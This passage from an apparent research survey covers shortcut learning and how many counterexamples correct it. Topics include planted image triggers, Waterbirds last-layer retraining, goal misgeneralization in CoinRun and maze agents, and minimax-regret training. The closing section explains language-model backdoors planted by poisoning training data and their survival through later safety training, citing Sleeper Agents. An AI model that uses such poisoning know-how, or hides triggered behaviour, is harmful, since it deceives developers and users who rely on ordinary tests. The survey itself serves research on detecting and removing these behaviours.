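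A rise of 10 points doesn't always change the network's answer. Accuracy on marked images of other classes began to drop more clearly at around 10 to 100 marked training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

Natural backgrounds can have the same effect. The researchers used a collection of 60 kinds of object photographed in six settings. They removed every training image with a particular setting, such as autumn, then put back ten images of one kind of object in that setting. In five of nine trials, these ten images made the network misclassify significantly more of the other objects in that setting as that kind.

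A single marked image can teach a network a shortcut because no other image contains the planted pattern, so the other images don't counteract what the network learns from it. A single photograph of a wolf, however, may do little to correct a dog detector, because it contradicts a rule that 10,000 other photographs support.

Yang and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier, which makes this precise. Let $\gamma$ be the share of the chosen class that has the pattern, $S$ the pattern's squared strength, and $\sigma^2$ the random variation of the same pixels in other images. Solving their equations for small $\gamma$ shows that adding the pattern raises the classifier's output by about

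$$r\cdot\frac{\gamma S/2}{\gamma S/2+\sigma^2},$$

where $r$ is the average amount by which the output for that class would fall short of its target without the pattern. The pattern reaches half its greatest possible influence when $\gamma=2\sigma^2/S$. If $S$ is 500 times $\sigma^2$, that is 0.4%, or 24 images in a class of 6,000. If the pixels hardly vary otherwise, like the black corner of a scanned digit, a single image can be enough.

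### Removing the marked images afterwards

Deleting the marked images and continuing to train doesn't remove the shortcut. Yang and colleagues started with networks trained on data that included 3 to 100 marked images, then trained them for 70 more passes through the data without those images, as many as in the original training. The pattern's influence stayed about the same in all three collections. A second method, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images, also failed.

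Going by the linear model, this is because images without the pattern contain no evidence about what it means, so training on them does little to change the weight the network has learned. Two changes to the original training did help, though neither prevented the shortcut completely. One was weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, and the other was adding random noise to the images, which increases $\sigma^2$ in the formula.

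### Birds on the wrong background

Planted patterns appear in few of the training images in these experiments, but a background can be a shortcut in almost every one. Researchers often study this case with Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land.

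The training set has 4,795 pictures in four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Bird and background match in two of the groups, which have 3,498 and 1,057 pictures. The other two groups have 184 and 56 pictures, for a total of 240 counterexamples, or 5% of the training set. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, was 98.1%, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%.

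They then tested whether the network had failed to learn what the birds look like. They built versions of the dataset with different counterexample rates, trained a network on each, and tested the networks on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Counterexample rate in training | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
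| 0% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched pictures could recognise the birds once the background was removed. Its output for a whole picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. It had the right information but gave too much weight to the background.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. If the features are good and only their weights are wrong, replacing this one layer should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues did this in four steps:

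1. Train the whole network on the unbalanced data as usual.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last.
3. Make a balanced set by taking every picture from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
4. Train a new last layer on this set, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. Repeat with ten random samples and average the results.

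Half the pictures in the balanced set are counterexamples, so the background no longer predicts the label. When the balanced pictures were new to the network, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue for the common groups.

The method also worked on three other tasks, though less well on the two that use text. In the table, the second column of results is for new balanced data, and the third is for a balanced part of the original training set. For the last column, the researchers kept the rare groups out of the first round of training and used them only to retrain the last layer.

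| Task (shortcut) | Ordinary training | New data | Training data reused | Rare groups held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| Blond or dark hair (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 89.0% |
| MNLI sentence pairs (negation words) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| Toxic comments (groups mentioned) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% |

### How much balanced data is enough

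The smallest group in the Waterbirds training data has 56 pictures, so each balanced sample drawn from that data had 224, of which 112 were counterexamples. Retraining the last layer on these samples raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.2%, although the researchers used other labelled pictures to choose the strength of the penalty. The network had already trained on the pictures in these samples, but at a counterexample rate of 5%. Raising the rate to 50% for the last layer made the same counterexamples far more effective. Fewer than 224 pictures might also work, since the size of the smallest group determined that number.

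Such a small amount of data is enough only because the earlier layers stay unchanged. When the researchers reset more of the network and retrained it on the balanced held-out pictures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.7% if they reset the last block of layers and 35.6% if they reset the entire network. Resetting the entire network gave 77.8% on the hair-colour task. There were enough balanced pictures for a network to learn which of its existing features to use, but too few for it to learn those features from scratch.

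Counterexamples can also help more when the network hasn't already trained on them. On toxic comments, reusing training data raised worst-group accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for new data. The network may have memorised the rare training examples, so that it classifies them correctly for reasons that don't apply to new ones. The last column of the table supports this explanation. On hair colour, the rare photographs helped more when they were used only in the second round of training (89.0%) than when they were used in both (80.7%). A team with few counterexamples might therefore do better to save them for the repair, though on Waterbirds this made almost no difference.

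### Features the network never learned

Retraining the last layer can't add features that the rest of the network doesn't compute. On Waterbirds, most of the useful features came from ImageNet pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a last layer on ImageNet features, without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. Without ImageNet pretraining, it was 6.9% before last-layer retraining and 53.9% after. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence that networks learn the intended feature while learning a shortcut.

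The hair-colour task gives better evidence. A network trained on it from random weights improved from 39.8% to 85.0%, so it must have learned most of what it needed from the unbalanced photographs.

A test with coloured digits shows how the first round of training limits the repair. Researchers trained a small network from random weights to sort digits into five classes, each of which usually had its own colour. They then retrained the last layer on digits in random colours. For comparison, a network trained on digits whose colours were unrelated to their class scored 94.5%.

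| Counterexample rate in first training | Worst group before repair | Worst group after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 0% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

With 5% counterexamples, the first network reached a worst-group accuracy of only 40.8%, but it had learned enough about shape for the repair to bring it close to the best possible result. With 0.5%, the repair recovered less.

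The limit is more severe when the intended feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut. Shah and colleagues showed that a network ignores a photograph of a car or truck if a digit above it predicts every label. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of such a network and found that its features were about as useful for telling cars from trucks as those of a network trained on digits alone, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%. But if the digit was wrong in 1% of the original training pictures, retraining the last layer brought accuracy close to that of a network trained on the vehicles alone.

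More data can't make up for missing features. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When the two conflict, a standard network follows the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on about 1.2 million images, after a program had removed their original textures, raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the retrained last layer and to 60.3% with the fully trained network.

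### Fine-tuning on images without the shortcut

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, report results that seem to contradict those on Waterbirds. They used CIFAR-10, the same collection of vehicle and animal pictures that Yang and colleagues used, and planted a small box in 60% to 90% of the training pictures. The position of the box revealed the class. They then fine-tuned each network on 2,500 pictures without boxes.

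They tested the networks on four versions of the test pictures: with no box, with the box in the correct position, with the box in a random position, and with a correct box on a randomly chosen picture. For the last version, the score is the percentage of answers that follow the box instead of the picture. A network that ignored the box would have about the same accuracy on the first three versions and score about 10% on the last. The table shows results for networks whose original training set had boxes in 60% of the pictures.

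| Repair method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. After fine-tuning at either rate, the networks did fairly well on pictures without boxes, but when a picture had a box, they usually still followed it. Retraining the last layer helped somewhat, but accuracy with random boxes was still only 36.3%.

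### Clean images and balanced images

The two studies used different kinds of data for the repair, so their results don't conflict. Half the pictures in a balanced Waterbirds set are counterexamples, in which the background points to the wrong bird. None of the 2,500 clean pictures in the box experiment is a counterexample, because a missing box doesn't point to any class. The rule "follow the box if there is one, otherwise look at the picture" gives the right answer for every picture in both rounds of training, so fine-tuning on clean pictures never penalizes following the box. The same applies to the networks that Yang and colleagues trained further after deleting the marked images.

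Lubana and colleagues tested last-layer retraining as one of several methods that rely on clean data. Their table shows that it fails with clean data, but doesn't show how it would do with misplaced boxes. The networks could still classify pictures without boxes, so retraining on a balanced set might well have worked.

Both studies also show that a repair needs testing on images that contain the shortcut, since tests only on images without it would have missed the problem. A Waterbirds network trained in the ordinary way scored 93.7% on the grey background but 73.8% on its worst group. A network fine-tuned on clean pictures scored 75.7% without a box but 23.6% with a random box.

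Fine-tuning on clean pictures did sometimes change what a network relied on. When 90% of the original pictures had boxes, fine-tuning at the medium learning rate left accuracy with random boxes at 49.6%, about twice as high as when 60% had them. When every training picture had a box, fine-tuning changed the network's behaviour even at a small learning rate. The researchers argue that this network had learned nothing useful about the pictures themselves, so it had to learn a new way to classify them. A network that already classifies clean pictures well needs to change less. But the trend from 60% to 90% did not appear at the small learning rate, or on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

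### Moving away from the old weights

Lubana and colleagues explain the failure of fine-tuning by looking at the path between the old and the new weights. If $\theta_0$ is the network before fine-tuning and $\theta$ the network after it, the points on the straight line between them are

$$(1-t)\,\theta+t\,\theta_0,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Each point on the line between the two networks is itself a complete network. The two are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the whole line, and separated by a barrier if it rises in between. The researchers conjecture that two networks separated by a barrier must rely on different features, as long as reordering the neurons can't remove the barrier. They prove this for a small network in a simplified setting and support it with experiments on larger ones.

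Fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate usually produced a network that was linearly connected to the old one and still relied on the box. A large learning rate moved the network across a loss barrier and made it ignore the box. But it may also destroy useful features, and then fine-tuning needs nearly as much data as training from scratch.

Their proposed method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, tries to cross the barrier while keeping the useful features. It minimises the sum of three terms:

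$$\ell(D_{\text{clean}};\theta)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_t\big|1-\ell(D_{\text{box}};(1-t)\theta+t\theta_0)\big|\;+\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar f_k^{\,\text{box}}-\bar f_k^{\,\text{clean}}\big\|^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean pictures. The second pushes the loss on pictures with boxes towards 1 at points between the old and new weights, which creates a barrier. The third pulls together the network's average features, $\bar f_k$, for pictures of class $k$ with and without boxes. Without the third term, the network could move to a different solution that still used the box. The researchers found that both added terms were necessary.

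The method works without counterexamples, but it needs both the original pictures with boxes and a set known to have none. It compares the two sets to train the network directly to ignore the box. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same with random boxes (73.4%) as without boxes (74.1%). The method did less well on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original training pictures had boxes, the repaired network scored 28.5% without a box and 72.9% with a correct one, so it still relied heavily on the box.

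### The same images with and without the mark

*Stable but Wrong*, a preprint by Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), directly compared counterexamples with clean images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then continued its training with a faint 4-by-4-pixel mark in the corner of every car picture. Afterwards, adding the mark to test pictures of other things changed the network's answer in 33.5% of cases, up from 1.2% before the marked training. The researchers call this share shortcut sensitivity. The network's accuracy on cars without the mark also fell, to 48.3%.

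To repair it, they added 10, 50 or 200 pictures to five more passes of training. About half were counterexamples, pictures of other things with the mark and their correct labels, and the rest were cars without the mark. The control group used the same pictures and labels but left out the mark. Both groups also trained on 5,000 examples per pass from the original collection, which helps prevent the overcorrection seen in the two-weight classifier.

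| Pictures added | Counterexamples among them | Sensitivity after repair | Sensitivity with the mark left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| 50 | about 25 | 0.101 | 0.248 |
| 200 | about 100 | 0.058 | 0.257 |

With 50 pictures, sensitivity fell by 0.234, compared with 0.087 in the control group. Accuracy on unmarked cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. About 25 counterexamples therefore removed roughly 70% of the sensitivity the network acquired from thousands of marked cars. Going from 25 to 100 helped much less than going from 5 to 25, and even after 100, the network was still more sensitive than before it saw any marked cars.

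In the control group, the improvement was about the same whether the researchers added 10 pictures or 200, so it probably came from the extra training on the 5,000 original examples. Adding ordinary pictures chosen at random gave almost the same result. Since the counterexamples and their controls differed only in the mark, the additional improvement with counterexamples must come from the evidence against the shortcut.

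Applying the same repair to a network that had not learned the shortcut never lowered its overall accuracy by more than one percentage point. The experiment used only one kind of mark, and the researchers chose its strength so that networks would rely on it heavily but still recognise at least 40% of unmarked cars. A stronger mark might have needed more counterexamples.

### Five observations in the right place

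Zhang and colleagues also compared targeted with random data in a simulated search for the best material. Each possible material is a point in a five-dimensional space. A program chooses which points to measure and uses the results to predict the quality of the others. The researchers designed the space so that the program would easily find a broad region, A, with an average quality of about 0.67, and overlook a small, remote region, B, which averages about 0.73.

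After 332 measurements, the program wrongly ranked A above B in 19 of 20 runs. The researchers excluded the other run, in which the program had found a third good region. They then added a few accurate measurements and let the program update its predictions.

| Measurements added | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random locations | 0 of 19 corrected | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Near region B | 13 of 19 corrected | 16 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

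A single measurement at the exact centre of B also corrected all 19 runs. In a control version where A really was better, none of the added measurements reversed the correct ranking.

It isn't surprising that random measurements failed. If B covered a fifth of the range in each of the five dimensions, it would fill only 0.03% of the space, and ten random points would almost certainly miss it. The problem is poor coverage rather than a shortcut, and the targeted measurements worked because the researchers already knew where the mistake was. Those measurements improved the ranking of A and B, but predictions for the rest of the space didn't improve to match. Someone who doesn't know that B exists has to find it first, which could take far more measurements than correcting the mistake.

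### When there are several shortcuts

Balancing becomes harder when a dataset has more than one shortcut. Waterbirds has four groups because it has two classes and two backgrounds. Each additional two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups, so three shortcuts give 16, some of which may be empty.

Suppose a dataset the size of Waterbirds had three independent shortcuts, each wrong in 5% of the pictures. About 650 of the 4,795 pictures would contradict exactly one shortcut, 34 would contradict exactly two, and probably at most one would contradict all three. In a repair set made up only of the 650, each shortcut would still be right about two-thirds of the time. Combining the 34 pictures that contradict two shortcuts with 34 that contradict one could bring all three down to 50%, but the repair set would then have only 68 pictures.

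The toxic-comment dataset has this difficulty because a comment can mention several of the eight groups of people that serve as shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues balanced it by assigning each comment to the smallest group it belonged to. This may be one reason worst-group accuracy reached only 70.1%, though the task is also harder than recognising birds.

A team that knows what the shortcuts are can make the missing combinations itself. For example, Xiao and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto random backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues then retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on these composites. Accuracy improved on new composites and on objects against plain black or in front of paintings, neither of which was in the retraining data. When they retrained on equal numbers of composites and original pictures, the network kept most of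 its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

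## Coins and mazes: how common counterexamples must be in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a counterexample is a situation where a wrong goal stops earning the same reward as the intended one, as when the ball-fetching robot's room contains a red cushion. In one simple video game, including counterexamples in 2% of training levels corrected most of the behaviour. In two other games, ordinary training needed them in about 10% of levels, though a method that seeks out counterexamples needed far fewer.

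### A coin that never moves

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin without hitting enemies or obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents (programs that choose actions) on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

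This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Getting stuck or running into an enemy would instead be a failure of capability. The proxy goal in this case was running right, which earned the same reward as collecting the coin in every training level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the experiment to explain how an AI system can draw the wrong general lesson from its training. "Goal" describes only behaviour here. As Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent's behaviour can fit a goal even if the agent doesn't represent that goal internally or want anything.

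An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it, which makes success rates misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels with randomly placed coins. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding obstacles. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their own agent, it earned almost the same reward as before.

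### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with randomly placed coins in some of the levels. With random coins in just 2% of levels, the agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and higher shares helped more. They didn't try shares between 0 and 2%, so a smaller share might have been enough.

If they used their standard set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels. Based on Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that simply runs right would get the coin by accident in more than half of these, so it would probably have missed the reward in fewer than 1% of all levels.

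It is also unclear which rule the counterexamples had to correct. The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. In an agent trained only on coins at the end, the critic predicted high reward near the end wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to its prediction. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times, although the critic's prediction was highest just before it. The actor had apparently learned "go right" and the critic "be at the wall". A coin lying against a wall halfway through a level would contradict the actor's rule but not the critic's.

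### Coins near the end and cheese near the corner

Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of every training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. They chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin probably had only three possible positions, two of them short of the end. These counterexamples were much more similar to each other than the rare ones Langosco and colleagues spread over the whole level, but they were also more common. Both sets worked, so the training levels didn't need to cover every position where the coin might later appear.

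A maze game gave a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to guide a mouse to cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

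A likely reason is that cheese two steps from the corner is only a mild counterexample. The rule "go to the corner, then look around" fits all the mazes with a small region but fails when the cheese is on the other side. In CoinRun, an agent running right comes close to most coins, so "run right and pick up the coin when it appears" would work almost as well for a coin in the middle of a level as for one near the end. But the two teams also used different training algorithms and networks, and Shah and colleagues had up to 100 million levels available, so the games may not fully explain the difference.

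Training can also miss situations that arise only late in an episode. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward if a monster catches it. It can pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples, although shields had never earned it any reward. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

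Lengthening the episodes was easy once the researchers knew that the missing situation was a world without monsters. Shah and colleagues see a core difficulty in the fact that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deploying a system.

### How near-perfect training can permit the wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that an agent can train on some counterexamples and still pursue the proxy goal. They argue that this is possible because training usually finds an agent that is only close to the best possible one.

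A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the average reward it earns on level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, scaled between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible reward under the intended goal. The distinguishing levels are the counterexamples. They make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the policy faces after training.

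Let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall in average reward that training tolerates. The first theorem states that if

$$\alpha\le\varepsilon,$$

then some policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}})-\beta C,$$

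where $\Lambda$ stands for the mixture of levels. In words, the policy is good enough to pass as a success in training but does badly by the intended goal in use.

This holds because a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each counterexample, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. For example, if 1% of training levels are counterexamples and training stops within 1% of the best possible average, an agent that fails all of them is still acceptable.

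The same reasoning gives a counterexample rate high enough to rule out such an agent. If a policy loses more than $C$ on every counterexample, its average loss is more than $\alpha C$, so it can't be within $\varepsilon$ of the best once $\alpha C$ reaches $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $C$ is one half, a counterexample rate of 2% is enough.

The theorem describes what training may accept but doesn't predict what an agent will learn. Without any counterexamples, only the agent's inductive bias can favour the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related lemma, that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

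### Thresholds in three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common counterexamples had to be in three small maze games. In the first two, the mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese. In the third, it earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up one key, and the proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. They tried counterexample rates of 0%, 0.001% to 10%, and 100%. Ordinary training, which draws new levels from a fixed mixture, gave the following thresholds.

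| Game | Usual training level | Counterexample | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

Below these rates, the agents still did well on the usual levels. On the counterexamples, they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the proxy goal.

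These percentages amount to many counterexamples. Training on the cheese games lasted 200 million steps. If each 128-step stretch of play used a new maze, the agent met about 1.6 million mazes, and a rate of 1% gave it about 16,000 counterexamples, which was not enough in the corner game. About 25 counterexamples removed most of an image classifier's reliance on a planted mark. One reason for the difference may be that a label provides the correct answer every time, while a mouse that runs to the empty corner gets no reward and no indication of where it should have gone.

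The threshold for the dish also depended on how many times the agent's input encoded its position. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When they encoded each once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low rates of counterexamples, and adding copies of the dish's position made it much less robust. As in the experiments on sentence pairs, a shortcut that was easier to extract took more counterexamples to correct.

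Longer training helped a little in the dish game. Agents with a counterexample rate of 0.1% gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued beyond 200 million steps, but at lower rates even 1.5 billion steps were not enough. This roughly agrees with the two-weight dog classifier, which needed ten times as much training whenever counterexamples became ten times rarer. By that ratio, a rate of 0.01% would need 100 times as many steps as a rate of 1%, and 1.5 billion is only 7.5 times the original 200 million.

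### Training on the levels with the highest regret

Instead of waiting for rare levels to come up, a training program can look for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent earns there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A second program, called the adversary, chooses a mixture of levels that makes the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent trains to make it small. The objective is therefore

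$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\,G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

known as minimax regret. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret if the cheese is there and high regret if it is elsewhere. The adversary will therefore keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it.

The second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in use, however rare counterexamples are in the original training levels. The adversary could have chosen the same mixture of levels that the policy meets in use, so the policy's regret on that mixture can't exceed its worst-case regret. In the paper's setting, some policy does as well as possible on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in use.

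A real adversary can't examine every level. The researchers tested two practical versions, which share the first two of these steps:

1. Generate new levels from the ordinary mixture, estimate the agent's regret on each, and keep those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels.
2. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their regret estimates.
3. Make randomly edited copies of the levels just used, and keep the copies that also have high regret.

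Prioritised level replay, the simpler version, stops after the second step. ACCEL is the version with edits. Both resemble the search for false alarms in face detection, except that they select levels with high regret instead of images the detector mislabels.

Suppose 0.1% of new levels are counterexamples. A million new levels would include about 1,000 of them, and if the program kept them all, they would fill a quarter of the store. The agent would then train on counterexamples about 240 times as often as under ordinary training. In the experiments, the adversary chose counterexamples far more often than chance in nearly every case.

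Regret-based training lowered the thresholds. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked at a rate of 1%, and some worked at lower rates, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL did best when it used exact regret values, which a separate program computed by solving each maze. This combination was robust in all three games at every rate above zero that the researchers tried, down to 0.001%. However, regret-based training took about twice as long, because the adversary also has to run the agent on some levels only to score them.

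The adversary also helped when the counterexamples were all alike. In one version of the corner game, the cheese stayed within a region near the corner during training. Ordinary training did badly however large the researchers made that region, while agents trained with the regret-based methods sometimes learned to find the cheese anywhere. But when the researchers tried 122 cheese positions in the same maze, even some robust agents failed at a few isolated positions, and their average scores would not have revealed these failures.

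Searching for levels with low reward would not have the same effect, because the lowest rewards come from levels that are impossible to solve. When the researchers tried this, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixtures, and the agents didn't learn to do well even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so an adversary that measures regret correctly would not favor it.

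### Levels that the search misses

The adversary can't increase the share of counterexamples if it never finds one. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese, so its edits could copy a counterexample but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one. When the original mixture contained no counterexamples, ACCEL failed, but it succeeded once the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random place. The method doesn't require knowledge of the proxy goal, but its designers have to let it change the feature that separates the proxy from the intended goal.

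Wrong regret estimates caused another failure. Outside simple mazes, nobody can calculate the best possible reward, so the researchers also tried an estimate based on the highest reward the agent had earned on each level. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one. Its true regret is about two chests, but the estimate is close to zero, so the adversary discards the level. This is likely in the key game, where chests are scarce in the counterexamples and the agent rarely does well by chance. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

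Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found related problems with existing estimates of regret. Methods that choose from randomly generated levels also failed in larger environments, where useful levels are harder to find by chance. Their program builds each level while the agent explores it and estimates regret by comparing the highest reward the critic predicted during a run with what happened afterwards. They report better results than earlier methods, especially in large environments.

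This may not help against proxy goals. Mead and colleagues designed the estimate to find difficult levels, and a level with the coin in an unusual place may be easy. The CoinRun critic predicted no extra reward when a coin was visible, so an estimate based on its predictions might not reflect a missed coin. To avoid unsolvable levels, Mead and colleagues' method also scores any level the agent has never solved as zero, which could exclude solvable levels where the agent always pursues the proxy goal.

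### Correct rewards on rare levels

The regret results all assume that the reward is correct on the rare levels. This is easy to ensure in a game that gives a point for touching the cheese, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a reward function may be wrong in these unusual cases. An adversary could then make matters worse by selecting levels where the agent behaves as intended but the reward function gives it a low score. Search engines have the same problem when unlabelled correct answers end up among their hard negatives.

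Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct their CoinRun agent without any reward on the new levels. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, and their algorithm compared the agent's observations with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. The algorithm produced two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, which required no human choice, got it in 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is harder for others to check.

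### Training on a second goal

If training contains no counterexamples, the feature an agent uses can vary between experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it usually followed colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape generally had more influence than colour in their mazes.

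They also tested whether further training replaces an earlier goal. They trained 12 agents, each to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained copies of them on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. For each of 276 pairs of objects, they put both in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others.

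After the second round of training, the agents still tended to choose objects that shared a feature with their first goal, even if the second goal lacked that feature. The mazes in the second round contained only the new object, so a preference for the old one never reduced the agent's reward. Similarly, fine-tuning an image classifier on pictures without a planted box did not penalize it for relying on the box.

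The first goal also affected what the agents learned from the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents became more attracted to that feature and learned much less about the second goal's new features. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would be less attracted to rings than one whose first object had not been red. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, since the agent can already find the new object by its colour and so gets little training signal to learn its shape.

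## Hidden behaviours in language models: what later training leaves in place

Brown and Young's agents stayed attracted to their first goal because the second round of training never penalised this. Language models can keep a hidden behaviour for the same reason. A backdoor is a learned association between a rare cue in the input and a behaviour, such as switching from English to German whenever a certain phrase appears. Without the cue, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by adding examples of it to the training data, a method called poisoning.

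The model has then learned the rule "answer in English, unless the phrase appears". The direct counterexample is a prompt that contains the phrase, paired with an English answer. A developer who doesn't know the phrase can't write one. Ordinary examples don't contain the phrase, so they fit the rule equally well with or without the exception.

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Anthropic's Claude to have two backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that these backdoors survived standard later training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Further fine-tuning on examples of good answers was the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models.

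### A few hundred documents

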